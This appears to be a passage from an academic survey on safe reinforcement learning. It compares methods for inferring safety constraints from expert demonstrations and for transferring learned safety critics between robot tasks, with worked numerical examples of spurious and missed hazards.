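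Later work shows that training on demonstrations doesn't by itself keep a learner within the demonstrated behaviour. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) set limits on a robot's position and velocity at the lowest and highest values in the training demonstrations. It then fine-tuned two robot-control models on those demonstrations and ran them on four simulated manipulation tasks of the kind they had trained on. On average, $\pi_{0.5}$ stayed inside the position limits in 51.42 per cent of steps, and inside both position and velocity limits in 48.09 per cent. For Fast-WAM, the figures were 22.99 and 20.01 per cent. Allowing only behaviour shown to be safe therefore requires enforcing the limits explicitly, as CoCoRL does when it solves its CMDP.

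Those percentages aren't accident rates, since a step outside the demonstrated range may be harmless. A range set separately for each feature also lacks CoCoRL's guarantee. For the two experts above, that range would be a square containing (0.6, 0.6), which breaks the limit $x_1+x_2\le 0.8$ that both experts respect.

*To Do or Not to Do* (2026) builds safe sets from demonstrations for robots that act on camera images, and uses a recovery controller to keep the robot inside them. The method uses the policy's perception system to find the regions where perception is good enough for the policy to act. The paper includes trials on a real robot arm. The limitations it lists are similar to the objections to this view. The safe sets are specific to a goal, the demonstrations must cover the region around that goal, and the recovery controller can be overly conservative in tight spaces.

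*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) applies the same geometry to language models. It starts from the same two facts about CMDPs, that the safe region is a convex polyhedron and that constraints are linear in feature expectations. It learns the flat sides of such a region in a language model's internal features, so that the model's output can be controlled without retraining. Theorem 1 doesn't automatically apply here, because CoCoRL assumes linearity of the cost, while linearity in a language model depends on evidence that the model represents concepts as linear directions.

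### The charge that the learner only replays its experts

Kim and colleagues, whose paper appeared at about the same time as the first version of CoCoRL, call the method elegant but object that it makes the learner replay the experts' behaviour. They conclude that it cannot meaningfully generalise and might be "extremely suboptimal on any new task".

"Replay" is accurate when there is one feature for every state and action. It is too strong with coarser features, because the learner may use any policy with the right feature totals. The worry about reward applies in both cases. Suppose the target task rewards the robot for spending as little time as possible on ramps and in crowds. The two features add up to 0.8 for every policy in the hull, so the learner cannot improve its reward, while an unconstrained robot could choose (0.1, 0.1). If the features really can only add cost, the unconstrained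 robot is also safe, and the constraint has caused negative transfer.

A learner can take on some of this over-conservatism without getting the guarantee. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, also infer a shared constraint from experts with unknown rewards. They simulated two kinds of expert on a 6-by-6 grid, one that liked grass and one that liked rocks, and recorded ten trips from each. Neither kind could enter water. The method correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary cells that no expert had visited.

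This happens because the method scores a constraint by how probable the recorded trips would be if experts chose among all permitted paths, with better paths more likely. If ten equally good paths are open, each has a probability of 1/10. Forbidding an unvisited cell that two of them cross raises the probability of each remaining path to 1/8. The constraint then seems to explain the recordings better, whether or not the cell is dangerous. Shah and colleagues stop adding forbidden cells when the gain becomes small, which may leave a dangerous cell open.

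Corollary 1 answers Kim and colleagues by showing that a method that allows more than the hull must use information beyond safe demonstrations with unknown rewards. Their own method assumes that the learner knows each task's reward and has a reasonable set of candidate constraints to choose from. Zhang and colleagues also rely on a known reward, which they need for their simulated alternatives. Papadopoulos and Vouros add a score for each step that combines expected reward with an estimate of safety, so their method can choose a step that no expert took if its score is high enough.

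The reply doesn't show that such assumptions are wrong. For the robot on ramps and in crowds, refusing (0.1, 0.1) means ignoring something any engineer would know. The view is strongest where nobody can vouch for an extra assumption and a single missed hazard would be very harmful. Where the learner knows what the expert was rewarded for, it can check, for each action the expert didn't take, whether the expert had any reason to take it.

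## The view that only what the expert gave up reward to avoid should be forbidden

On the second view, the learner should forbid something on route A but leave the storeroom open, because the expert gave up no reward by staying out of there. The main argument for this view is that the constraint transfers better, since a robot that follows it can still deliver a parcel to the storeroom.

The main argument against this view is that the storeroom may still be dangerous. Anyone who adopts the view is betting that most places an expert has no reason to visit are harmless.

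Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also argue for this view because a simple reward with a few hard constraints often describes an expert more succinctly than one complicated reward. They turned the view into an algorithm, which became the starting point for later methods.

### A model of an imperfect expert

Real experts make mistakes, so Scobee and Sastry use the maximum-entropy model, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues presented in 2008. The expert may take any permitted trajectory $\tau$, but takes those with a higher total reward $R(\tau)$ exponentially more often. If the constraint forbids the set $\hat F$, then

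$$P(\tau\mid\hat F)=\frac{e^{\beta R(\tau)}}{Z(\hat F)}\ \text{ if } \tau \text{ avoids } \hat F,\ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise},\qquad Z(\hat F)=\sum_{\tau' \text{ avoiding } \hat F} e^{\beta R(\tau')} .$$

The parameter $\beta$ measures how consistently the expert maximises reward. At $\beta=0$ the expert acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows it approaches a perfect optimiser. The inverse, $1/\beta$, is called the temperature. The model is called maximum-entropy because its distribution has the highest entropy, or is the most spread out, of all those with the same average reward.

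The likelihood of $N$ independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities. Their numerators depend only on the demonstrations, so a constraint can raise the likelihood only by making $Z(\hat F)$ smaller. The best constraint therefore allows every demonstration and removes as much as possible of the probability that the expert would otherwise give to other trajectories.

For the delivery robot at a temperature of 1, the probability that the expert takes B is

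$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{with no constraint:}\quad & \frac{e^{8}}{e^{10}+e^{8}+e^{5}}\approx 0.119,\\
\text{with A forbidden:}\quad & \frac{e^{8}}{e^{8}+e^{5}}\approx 0.953,\\
\text{with A and C forbidden:}\quad & 1 .
\end{aligned}
$$

Forbidding A makes each recorded trip about eight times as probable, so ten trips raise the odds of that constraint by a factor of about a billion. Forbidding C as well raises each trip's probability by a further factor of only 1.05, but these factors multiply to 2.6 after 20 trips and about 129 after 100. Suppose the learner initially treats a forbidden storeroom as a hundred times less likely than an open one. After 95 trips along B, it will rate the forbidden storeroom as more likely, although none of those trips went near the storeroom.

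Whether that is a mistake depends on how noisy the expert is. If route C were open, an expert as noisy as the model would take it about once in 21 trips and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of never taking it in 100 trips, so 100 trips without a visit would be good evidence that the storeroom is off limits. A fully optimal expert never takes C whether or not it is forbidden, so more data from the same task strengthens the spurious hazard.

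The learner would avoid this with a higher $\beta$. At $\beta=3$, a hundred trips favour closing the storeroom by a factor of only about 1.01. But the learner can't find the right value from recordings of B alone, because a careful expert with an open storeroom and a careless expert with a closed one both take B nearly every time. Scobee and Sastry leave $\beta$ out of most of their formulas by assuming that the reward already has the right scale. If it doesn't, the learner misjudges how careful the expert is and, as a result, what is forbidden.

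### When to stop forbidding

Scobee and Sastry point out that if the learner may forbid any set of state-action pairs, the maximum-likelihood choice is always to forbid every pair missing from the demonstrations. A learner could avoid this by choosing from a library of plausible constraints, or by adding a penalty for each thing it forbids. Scobee and Sastry instead add constraints one at a time and stop early.

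Each candidate is a single state, action or feature, such as wetness. In each round, the algorithm calculates the share of the expert's expected trajectories that would contain each candidate. It discards any candidate that appears in a demonstration and forbids the remaining one with the largest share. This greedy method takes the best next step without planning ahead, so it may miss the best combination. Scobee and Sastry prove that after $i$ rounds it has removed at least $1-(1-1/i)^i$ of the probability that the best $i$ candidates could remove. This bound is 75 per cent after two rounds and never falls below 63 per cent.

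The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between the model and the recordings. It measures the mismatch by the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\text{demo}}\,\|\,P_{\hat F}\big)=\sum_{\tau}P_{\text{demo}}(\tau)\,\ln\frac{P_{\text{demo}}(\tau)}{P(\tau\mid\hat F)},$$

where $P_{\text{demo}}(\tau)$ is the share of demonstrations that follow $\tau$. If they all follow B, this is simply $-\ln P(B\mid\hat F)$. It starts at 2.13, falls to 0.05 once A is forbidden, and reaches 0 if C is forbidden too. In their experiments, Scobee and Sastry required an improvement of more than 0.1. With that threshold the algorithm forbids A, for an improvement of 2.08, and leaves the storeroom open.

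The divergence depends only on the proportions of the demonstrations, not their number, so the storeroom stays open after 100 trips or a million. The growing factor in the likelihood calculation is therefore not a danger for every method built on this model, and a sensible stopping rule removes it here.

However, the rule leaves the storeroom open only because C is much worse than B. At a temperature of 1, a threshold of 0.1 leaves an unvisited route open only if it is worth at least about 2.25 less than the expert's. If C were worth 6 instead of 5, the algorithm would close it after a single trip along B. It would also close a fourth corridor worth 8, because doing so gives an improvement of 0.67. Raising $\beta$ doesn't help there, since that corridor and B are equally good and therefore equally probable at any temperature. An expert gives up no reward by avoiding that corridor, so the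 view would leave it open.

The sign and the water are equally good candidates, so the algorithm arbitrarily forbids one and then stops, because forbidding the other too gains nothing.

Scobee and Sastry's simulation shows how the method misses hazards. An agent had to cross a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom left corner to the bottom right, preferring short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found constraints that agreed with the true ones, but it didn't find them all. It missed the one that forbade moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading right would hardly ever make that move anyway, so its absence from the demonstrations was weak evidence that it was forbidden. The gap was harmless in this task, but it would become a hazard if the goal were up and to the left, where the move would shorten the path.

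The share of spurious constraints in that simulation rose with lower thresholds and fell with more demonstrations. The result differs from the storeroom calculation because Scobee and Sastry drew their demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model itself. Their simulated expert wandered as much as the learner's model predicted, and with enough trips it crossed the safe cells, so the learner did not mark them as forbidden.

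A harder test used people walking around a real obstacle. The learner first inferred a reward from walks across the empty floor, then used walks by 16 volunteers to find what had changed. It marked some but not all of the cells covered by the obstacle in the middle, as well as three free cells. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but might also have marked more free cells.

The method also requires every demonstration to obey the constraint, so one careless trip through a puddle permanently rules out wetness as an explanation. The formula for $P(\tau\mid\hat F)$ is exact only if each action has only one possible outcome. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) removes this second restriction with a causal version of the model, and estimates the expert's risk tolerance together with the constraint.

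### A neural constraint and its transfer

Checking candidates one by one is impractical when states are continuous. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* replaces the list of candidates with a neural network $\zeta_\theta(s,a)$, which gives a number between 0 and 1, close to 1 if the action is allowed. A trajectory's score $\zeta_\theta(\tau)$ is the product of the scores of its steps. With $N$ expert trajectories $\tau_i$ and $M$ trajectories $\hat\tau_j$ from the learner's current policy, training follows the gradient

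$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\tau_i)\;-\;\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^{M}\nabla_\theta\ln\zeta_\theta(\hat\tau_j).$$

The first term raises the scores of the expert's behavior, and the second lowers the scores of the learner's. Where the expert and the learner behave alike, the terms cancel. The method then retrains the policy under the new constraint and repeats the process.

To keep the network from forbidding too much, the objective includes a regulariser that adds a penalty of $\delta\,|1-\zeta_\theta(\tau)|$ for each trajectory. The penalty grows as the network forbids more, so the network should forbid only what it needs to explain the expert's behaviour. In the experiments, $\delta$ was 0.5 or 0.6.

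This is still formally the maximum-entropy model, and training includes a matching bonus for varied behaviour. But the experiments set that bonus to zero, so the learner's policy is trained only to maximise reward. For the delivery robot, such a policy goes to A, then to B once A is forbidden, and has no reason to try C. The gradient therefore doesn't lower the storeroom's score, which fits the view better than the likelihood calculation does. But nothing keeps that score high either, because the regulariser covers only trajectories that the expert or the learner has taken. The score depends on how the network generalises from what it learned elsewhere.

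In the paper's transfer experiment, the walking robot was Ant, which has four legs and earned reward for moving away from its starting point. The researchers forbade all positions with $x<-3$ and gave the learner 45 expert trajectories of 500 steps each. They then transferred the constraint to the disabled Ant and to Point. Point earned reward for circling the origin counter-clockwise at a distance of 10, but the boundary at $x=-3$ prevents it from completing the circle.

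Two baselines learned constraints from the same task. The first was an ordinary classifier trained to tell expert trajectories from those of an agent with no constraint. The second adapted GAIL, an imitation method in which a network keeps learning to tell the learner from the expert. Averaged over five runs on each robot, agents under these two constraints earned less reward than the expert, and less even than an agent trained with no constraint. Episodes ended at the first violation when reward was measured, so the unconstrained agent earned more even though it lost reward by crossing the boundary. This is an early measured case of negative transfer from a learned constraint, but only in reward, since transfer did reduce violations.

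The GAIL baseline matched the expert on Ant, the source task, so its performance there did not show that its constraint was too broad.

The success of the paper's own constraint supports forbidding little, but it doesn't show that the regulariser was responsible. The baselines differ from the full method in several ways, and the paper individually tests two other components but not the regulariser. Point has no legs, so the researchers also retrained the constraint for it on Ant's $x$ and $y$ coordinates alone. This in effect told the learner which features mattered, so it couldn't confuse the boundary with Ant's posture.

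### Lowering the value of unfamiliar states

Papadopoulos and Vouros criticise multiplying scores along a trajectory because one unfamiliar step can give the whole trajectory a low score. Even ten steps that each score 0.9 give a product of only 0.35. The same objective can also be too permissive, because a high reward may outweigh a score of about 0.5 and lead the agent into places whose safety is unknown.

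Their algorithm, SafeQIL, trains a discriminator to estimate the probability $\phi(s)$ that a state is one the expert visited, rather than inferring a constraint. In familiar states the agent receives the task reward, and in unfamiliar ones it instead receives $\ln\phi(s)$, which is negative and falls as the state becomes less familiar. SafeQIL also discourages the estimated value of any action in an unfamiliar state from exceeding the value of a matching demonstrated step. (The text calls the match the closest demonstrated state, but the formula picks the lowest cosine similarity, which would be the least similar one. This may be a slip in the notation.) An agent that has strayed can still compare its options and return to familiar states, instead of giving up on the whole trajectory.

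Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, using 40 human demonstrations per task. They compared it with other methods, including VICRL, which learns a probability distribution over constraints, and SAC, the standard algorithm SafeQIL builds on, run without constraints. Each cell below gives average reward, then average cost. The learned agents' figures are averages over three runs.

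| Task | Human | SAC, no constraint | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49.2 | 5.3 / 34.2 | 21.9 / 63.0 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392.2 | 27.1 / 29.3 | 26.3 / 5.5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299.3 | −3.8 / 70.1 | −14.1 / 34.7 |
| Push a box | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245.4 | −0.6 / 57.2 | −9.1 / 55.8 |

SafeQIL cut safety costs by 30 to 92 per cent compared with SAC. But the human demonstrators incurred no costs, and in three of the four tasks they also earned more reward than SafeQIL. Better behaviour was therefore possible in those three tasks, so SafeQIL was too cautious in some places and not cautious enough in others.

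In the goal task, VICRL's learned constraint made no clear difference to cost. VICRL had a cost of 63.0, with a standard deviation of 10.8, while PPO, the algorithm it builds on, had a cost of 57.2 with the corresponding settings and no constraint. VICRL also had a higher cost than SAC, but comparing the two is not a fair test of the constraint because SAC is a different algorithm from PPO.

The evidence for the cap on values is also weak. When the researchers removed it in the goal task, average cost fell from 34.2 to 29.0, but the standard deviation rose from 2.7 to 14.0. They conclude that the cap makes learning more consistent, which is plausible but is based on three runs.

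None of these tests involved a new task, and SafeQIL's design suggests it would have difficulty with one. The storeroom is unfamiliar to a discriminator trained on trips along B, so SafeQIL would mostly replace the reward for delivering the parcel with a penalty, and the robot would stay away. In this case its behavior would match the more cautious view. Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge that the method may be too conservative or not conservative enough where demonstrations are sparse.

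### Simulating what the expert declined

Zhang and colleagues' method, Counterfactual KKT, stays closer to the idea of forgone reward. It simulates alternatives by randomly perturbing the expert's actions in a short stretch of a demonstration. If an alternative would have earned more reward than the expert's actions did, the method treats it as one the expert declined because it was forbidden.

A lemma in the paper justifies this under ideal conditions. Take $H$ steps starting from a state $x_0$ on the expert's path, and score them by

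$$J=\sum_{h=0}^{H-1}\gamma^h r(x_h,u_h)+\gamma^H V^*(x_H),$$

where $u_h$ is the action at step $h$ and $V^*(x_H)$ is the most reward that an agent can still collect from the final state without breaking the constraint. If the alternative has a higher $J$ than an optimal expert's own steps, it must break the constraint somewhere in those $H$ steps, for the same reason that route A must. The last term matters because a short detour may pay well at first and leave the robot badly placed.

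The other half of the method uses the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which hold at the best solution of a well-behaved constrained problem. They require the gradient of the reward to balance the gradient of the constraint, weighted by a Lagrange multiplier that is zero wherever the constraint isn't binding. The network learns to satisfy a simplified, step-by-step version of these conditions on the demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also tried the version that links whole trajectories, but it was numerically unstable.

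The lemma guarantees only that each alternative contains at least one forbidden step, and the method can't identify which step it is. It trains the network to raise the average cost of all the steps, so it may mark harmless ones too. In five simulated robot tasks, 92 to 100 per cent of the selected alternatives contained a violation. Between 75 and 100 per cent of their individual states were forbidden, so in the worst task a quarter of the examples treated as forbidden were safe.

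In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the true forbidden region and the one learned by Zhang and colleagues' method, divided by their combined area, averaged 0.707. The average was 0.425 for ICSDICE, an earlier offline method that also learns from possibly unsafe recordings. These figures reflect where each method places the forbidden region, not how much it forbids, because Zhang and colleagues marked the highest-scoring 15 per cent of every map as unsafe. When a planner used their method's maps, the robot spent 4 to 9 per cent of its steps in forbidden places, compared with 14 to 21 per cent with ICSDICE.

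On the robot tasks, Zhang and colleagues did measure how much the method forbids. They compared the share of recorded steps that each learned constraint would allow with the share that was truly safe. The last column gives the violations by an agent trained under the full method's constraint.

| Robot and hidden limit | Truly safe | Alternatives only | KKT only | Both | Violations per 1,000 steps |
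|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, speed | 77% | 0% | 99% | 68% | 2.8 |
| Ant, joint speed | 63% | 0% | 89% | 53% | 15.3 |
| Hopper, foot angle | 45% | 0% | 59% | 24% | 17.6 |
| HalfCheetah, position | 51% | 0% | 39% | 36% | 54.3 |
| Walker, speed | 26% | 0% | 69% | 20% | 74.3 |

When trained only on the simulated alternatives, the network rejected everything. The resulting HalfCheetah agent never broke the limit, but its return was −3, compared with 2,338 under the full method. When trained only on the KKT conditions, the network usually allowed too much. Combining the two came closest on average, and led to 35 to 97 per cent fewer violations than ICSDICE across all five tasks.

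The combined constraint is much better calibrated, as Zhang and colleagues say, but it allowed too little in all five tasks. In Hopper, 45% of steps were safe, and the constraint must have rejected at least 21 of those 45 percentage points, so it treated nearly half of the safe steps as spurious hazards. The same agent still broke the limit 17.6 times per 1,000 steps. A method that starts from what the expert gave up reward to avoid can therefore still forbid far more than that once a neural network has to generalise from examples.

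Knowing the constraint's form limits this error but does not remove it. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the learner one demonstration, told it that the constraint was a boundary on the robot's position, and had it estimate only the boundary's location. The true boundary was at −3 for both robots. The learner estimated −2.98 for HalfCheetah and −2.05 for Ant, and the Ant estimate would forbid a safe strip almost one unit wide.

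The method also depends heavily on the reward. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the true reward with a learned one, violations in the Ant task with the joint-speed limit rose from 15.3 to 67.0 per 1,000 steps. The higher figure came from the better of two versions, which was trained using gradients of the true reward. A learner that doesn't know the reward wouldn't have those gradients.

These experiments, like those on SafeQIL, tested the constraint only in the task where the method learned it, but a robot in a new building would need a constraint that also works there. The simulated alternatives all start from states on the expert's path and last 24 steps, so they can show that turning towards the wet floor would have earned more reward. They don't reach the storeroom or an open stairwell in another building, so the network must extrapolate to both.

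## The view that a learned predictor of failure should be carried over

On the third view, a robot should fail where failures do little harm, train a safety critic on the results, and carry the critic over to tasks where failures do serious harm. A robot that can fall safely can test for hazards itself instead of working out what the expert was avoiding. If it drives into the storeroom repeatedly and comes out upright every time, it has direct evidence that the storeroom is safe. It can test the dry corridor that the expert avoided because of the noise in the same way.

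Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, suggest learning about failure from simulation, slow-moving robots, training with a person present, and existing records such as those of car accidents. They also argue that a failure is easier to recognise than to define in advance. People can see that a robot has fallen, for example, without being able to list every combination of speed, turn and floor that leads to a fall.

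The main objection is that falls depend on the floor, how the robot moves and what it does next, and the critic learns a mixture of all three.

### How SQRL trains and uses a critic

Srinivasan and colleagues' algorithm, Safety Q-functions for Reinforcement Learning (SQRL), needs only a failure signal $I(s)$, which is 1 if the robot has failed in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. An episode ends at the first failure. The critic estimates a discounted probability of failure, $Q(s,a)$, from a Bellman equation, which ties each estimate to the one a step later:

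$$Q(s,a)=I(s)+\big(1-I(s)\big)\,\gamma_{\text{safe}}\;\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big].$$

Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the action that the policy takes there. A failed state has a value of 1. Any other state has the average value of what follows, multiplied by $\gamma_{\text{safe}}$. Training adjusts a neural network until the two sides of the equation roughly agree, which raises the values of the steps leading up to each fall.

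In pre-training, the robot learns an easy task and the critic at the same time. It explores widely and favours actions whose estimated risk is just below a threshold $\epsilon$, because these show most clearly where the boundary lies. The robot samples several actions from its policy, discards those for which the critic estimates $Q(s,a)>\epsilon$, and picks from the rest. If none are left, it takes the action with the lowest estimate. In the experiments, this action usually steadied the robot but limited its reward for the rest of the episode.

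The target task keeps the mask and adds a penalty. Apart from a bonus for varied behaviour, the policy now maximises

$$r_{\text{target}}(s,a)+\nu\,\big(\epsilon-Q(s,a)\big),$$

where $\nu$ is a Lagrange multiplier. The mask stops a risky action at the moment of choice, and the penalty trains the policy to stop proposing it.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove, under strong assumptions, that masking keeps the failure probability below the threshold throughout learning. The critic must be exact, and pre-training must have covered every state and action encountered later. Each action must also have either no chance of leading directly to a given failure or a chance above $\epsilon$, so the proof does not cover small risks that add up. Their default settings were $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\gamma_{\text{safe}}=0.7$. On a floor where every step carries a 2 per cent chance of a fall, an exact critic with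 that discount would give a value of about 0.045, which is below the threshold, so the mask would let the robot continue. After 100 steps, the probability that it had fallen would be 87 per cent.

### Three transfer experiments

In the simplest of SQRL's three tests, a simulated walker with noisy steps can reach its goal over a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer, safer path around them. All the methods learned to reach the goal, but only SQRL was safe while learning, with a fall rate of 1 per cent.

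In another test, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk at 0.3 metres per second and then had to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning the faster gait with SQRL, and about three times as often with SAC, which was pre-trained in the same way but without a critic. Srinivasan and colleagues report that SQRL also worked when they raised the friction of the robot's feet by 25 per cent.

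The hardest test used a simulated five-fingered hand that had learned to rotate a cube by 90 degrees and now had to rotate it by 135. SQRL dropped the cube less often than any other method, but SAC performed the task better. Srinivasan and colleagues say that the safety policy can be overly cautious in this task. Both agents had the same pre-training apart from the critic, so the critic probably caused SQRL's lower performance. The result doesn't show how much of that loss came from spurious hazards, because SAC also took real risks and dropped the cube more often.

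An engineer can make the robot less cautious by raising the threshold $\epsilon$. At $\epsilon=0.05$ the walker took the long path around the lava, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge. But a higher threshold lets through dangerous actions as well as safe ones that the critic wrongly rates as risky, so it doesn't correct the critic's error about a particular action.

### A separate policy for getting out of trouble

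*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) uses much the same critic but has two policies. The task policy is trained only to maximise reward. When the critic estimates that the risk of the task policy's proposed action is above the threshold, a recovery policy, trained to lower that risk, acts instead. The algorithm records the outcome under the action the task policy proposed, so that the task policy learns what its proposals lead to. Without this relabelling, the robot rarely completed its task.

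Thananjeyan and colleagues scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in six simulated tasks, and 3 times in a test with a real surgical robot arm. Most of the competing methods, including a version of SQRL, used the same pre-trained critic, so Recovery RL's advantage over them came from how it used the critic.

The ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, give some support to carrying a critic over. In a task where a robot arm had to extract a block without toppling others, performance fell much more when the critic and the recovery policy had no pre-training than when they were pre-trained but stopped learning afterwards. However, the pre-training data came from the same environment, where the researchers had deliberately steered the robot towards obstacles or made it clumsy near the blocks.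 The ablation therefore shows that a critic can remain useful when the robot starts pursuing a reward, but not that it would work in a different environment.

### A critic that exaggerates on purpose

In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a critic to overestimate the chance of failure, because early critics are often wrong. They prove an upper bound on the failure probability after each policy update, and the bound falls as the average overestimate rises. In simulated navigation, manipulation and walking tasks, their method cut failures during training by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier methods, with similar or better reward. Stricter limits on failure led to fewer failures but slower progress. Even with a limit of zero, the robots failed quite often at first, because the critic was still inaccurate. In these experiments, they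 trained and used the critic in the same task.

The overestimate isn't uniform. The training objective raises the estimates of actions that the current policy favours and lowers those of actions common in the recorded data. If $\pi(a\mid s)$ is the policy's probability of an action and $\beta(a\mid s)$ is that action's share of the data, setting the derivative of the objective to zero shows that one exact update adds

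$$\alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}-1\right)$$

to the ordinary Bellman estimate, where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the pessimism.

Suppose $\alpha=0.1$, and turning into the storeroom has a true risk of 0.02 and makes up a tenth of the recorded actions at that junction. Once there is a parcel to deliver, the policy would choose that turn half the time. The update adds 0.4 to the true risk, so the critic's estimate is 0.42 and a threshold of 0.1 blocks the turn. The extra 0.4 would disappear if the robot gathered enough data on the storeroom, but it can't do that while the turn is blocked.

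The same formula can also underestimate risk. If an action makes up half the data but the policy now chooses it only a tenth of the time, the update subtracts 0.08 from its estimated risk. A true risk of 0.15 is then estimated at 0.07, and the action is allowed. The estimates are guaranteed to be pessimistic only on average over the policy's actions, so they can produce both spurious and missed hazards.

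In *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026), an agent learning to swing up a pole consistently satisfied its constraints under stronger pessimism, without losing much performance. But the paper also describes a trade-off between pessimism and exploration. Exploration matters more when the target task rewards the robot for visiting places it had little reason to visit in the source task.

### The policy that follows

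A critic can overestimate risk even if it was not designed to, because it predicts failure under a particular policy. Suppose an action leads to two slippery steps. If one policy has a 20 per cent chance of slipping on each step, its chance of a fall, without discounting, is $1-0.8^2=0.36$. If a second policy has a 2 per cent chance of slipping on each step, its chance of a fall is $1-0.98^2\approx0.04$. A threshold of 10 per cent blocks the action for the first policy and allows it for the second. Each estimate is correct for its own policy, but a critic trained on the first policy's falls will be far too strict for the second, and one trained on the second policy's falls will be too lenient for the first.

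Srinivasan and colleagues noticed this problem within a single training run. Early in training, the robot behaves almost randomly, so a sensible action often comes just before a reckless one and the critic learns to rate both as dangerous. They therefore train the critic on behaviour that it has already constrained, which means safe actions in the training data are followed by more safe behaviour. They also keep a small store of recent trips for the critic, so that old mistakes drop out.

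In practice, they apply the remedy only partly. They collect trajectories with the constrained policy but sample the next action $a'$ in the Bellman equation from the unconstrained one. They explain that sampling $a'$ from the constrained policy too would make the critic so pessimistic at the start that it would reject most safe actions.

Training only on careful behaviour also has a drawback. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a critic trained on the actions of a policy whose only aim is to avoid failure. In the paper's example, that policy may never grasp the bag the robot is supposed to move, so the critic's training data probably lacks actions it must later evaluate, such as dragging the bag along the table. The critic needs examples of the task's actions followed by careful behaviour.

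The problem grows as the forecast gets longer. Over ten slippery steps instead of two, the careful policy's risk is 18 per cent and the clumsy policy's is 89 per cent. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained critics to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot would stay up over a fixed number of future steps. Longer forecasts caught slowly developing falls better, but they were harder to train and could become over-conservative when conditions changed.

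### Brakes and the point of no return

A critic also depends on the dynamics, which are how the robot's body and surroundings respond to its actions. Control theorists describe this dependence with the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which the robot can no longer avoid failure. *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers* (2020) defines the tube for a given policy as the states from which that policy, under the given dynamics, can lead to a chosen target set. Changing the policy or the dynamics can therefore change the tube.

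Qadri and colleagues proved their result for constraints learned from demonstrations, but the same reasoning applies to a critic that predicts unavoidable failure. A robot moving at speed $v$, with brakes that decelerate it at a rate $b$, needs a distance of $v^2/(2b)$ to stop. At 4 m/s with a deceleration of 2 m/s², it needs 4 metres. If it is driving towards a wall at that speed and is less than 4 metres away, it will crash, so it learns to treat that state as forbidden.

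A second robot that can brake at 4 m/s² needs only 2 metres to stop, so under the first robot's constraint, the stretch between 2 and 4 metres from the wall is a spurious hazard. A third robot that can brake at only 1 m/s² needs 8 metres, so the stretch between 4 and 8 metres is a missed hazard. If it starts braking as hard as it can only when it reaches the constraint's 4-metre limit, it hits the wall at about 2.8 metres per second.

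The third robot crashes because it checks only its present state, as a mask like SQRL's does. If it used a model of its own brakes to plan a whole trip that stayed out of the forbidden set, it would start braking at 8 metres, because 4 metres is too late. Qadri and colleagues use the same argument to show that a constraint learned on a very agile robot is not over-conservative for a less agile one, as long as the less agile robot optimises its policy afresh.

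They also claim that a constraint learned on a moderately agile robot makes a sluggish one over-conservative, but the braking example contradicts this. If brakes of 2 m/s² can't prevent a crash, brakes of 1 m/s² can't either, so the constraint forbids nothing that the third robot could have done safely. The same holds whenever the sluggish robot's possible actions are a subset of the other's and the two are otherwise alike. In these cases, only transfer to a more agile robot creates spurious hazards.

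Qadri and colleagues suggest learning constraints from features that don't depend on the dynamics. For the three robots, the distance to the wall divided by the robot's own stopping distance would work, since the limit is 1 for all of them. They also propose learning a constraint on several robots and keeping only the states that are forbidden for all of them. Adding a robot with brakes of 20 m/s² would shrink the forbidden stretch to 0.4 metres, which is close to the wall itself. A robot with weak brakes would then have to plan ahead, because a step-by-step check would warn it even later than before.

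### A penalty weight from another task

Even an accurate critic can make a robot too cautious if the robot reuses a Lagrange multiplier from the source task. A weight of 5 means that the robot gives up a reward of 1 to avoid any risk above 0.2. If every reward in the target task is ten times smaller, the same weight makes it refuse a delivery at any risk above 0.02. (Larger rewards cause the opposite problem, because they can outbid the penalty.)

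An error in the critic makes this worse. Suppose an action is worth 1 and has a true risk of 0.02, but the carried-over critic estimates 0.3. At a weight of 5, the penalty is 1.5 and the robot doesn't take the action. With the correct estimate, the penalty would be 0.1 and it would. Lowering the weight to 3 would also make the robot take the action, but it would then take any action of the same worth whose true risk is 0.3.

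*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested fixed weights from 0.3 to 1,000 in each of five simulated environments to measure how much the usable weight varies. The largest weight that kept the average return above 75 per cent of its value without a penalty was 1 in DarkRoom, 10 in CarGoal and HalfCheetah, and 30 in PointGoal and Ant. In DarkRoom, the next weight tested, 3, reduced the average return by at least a quarter, so a weight that is acceptable in Ant would be far too high there.

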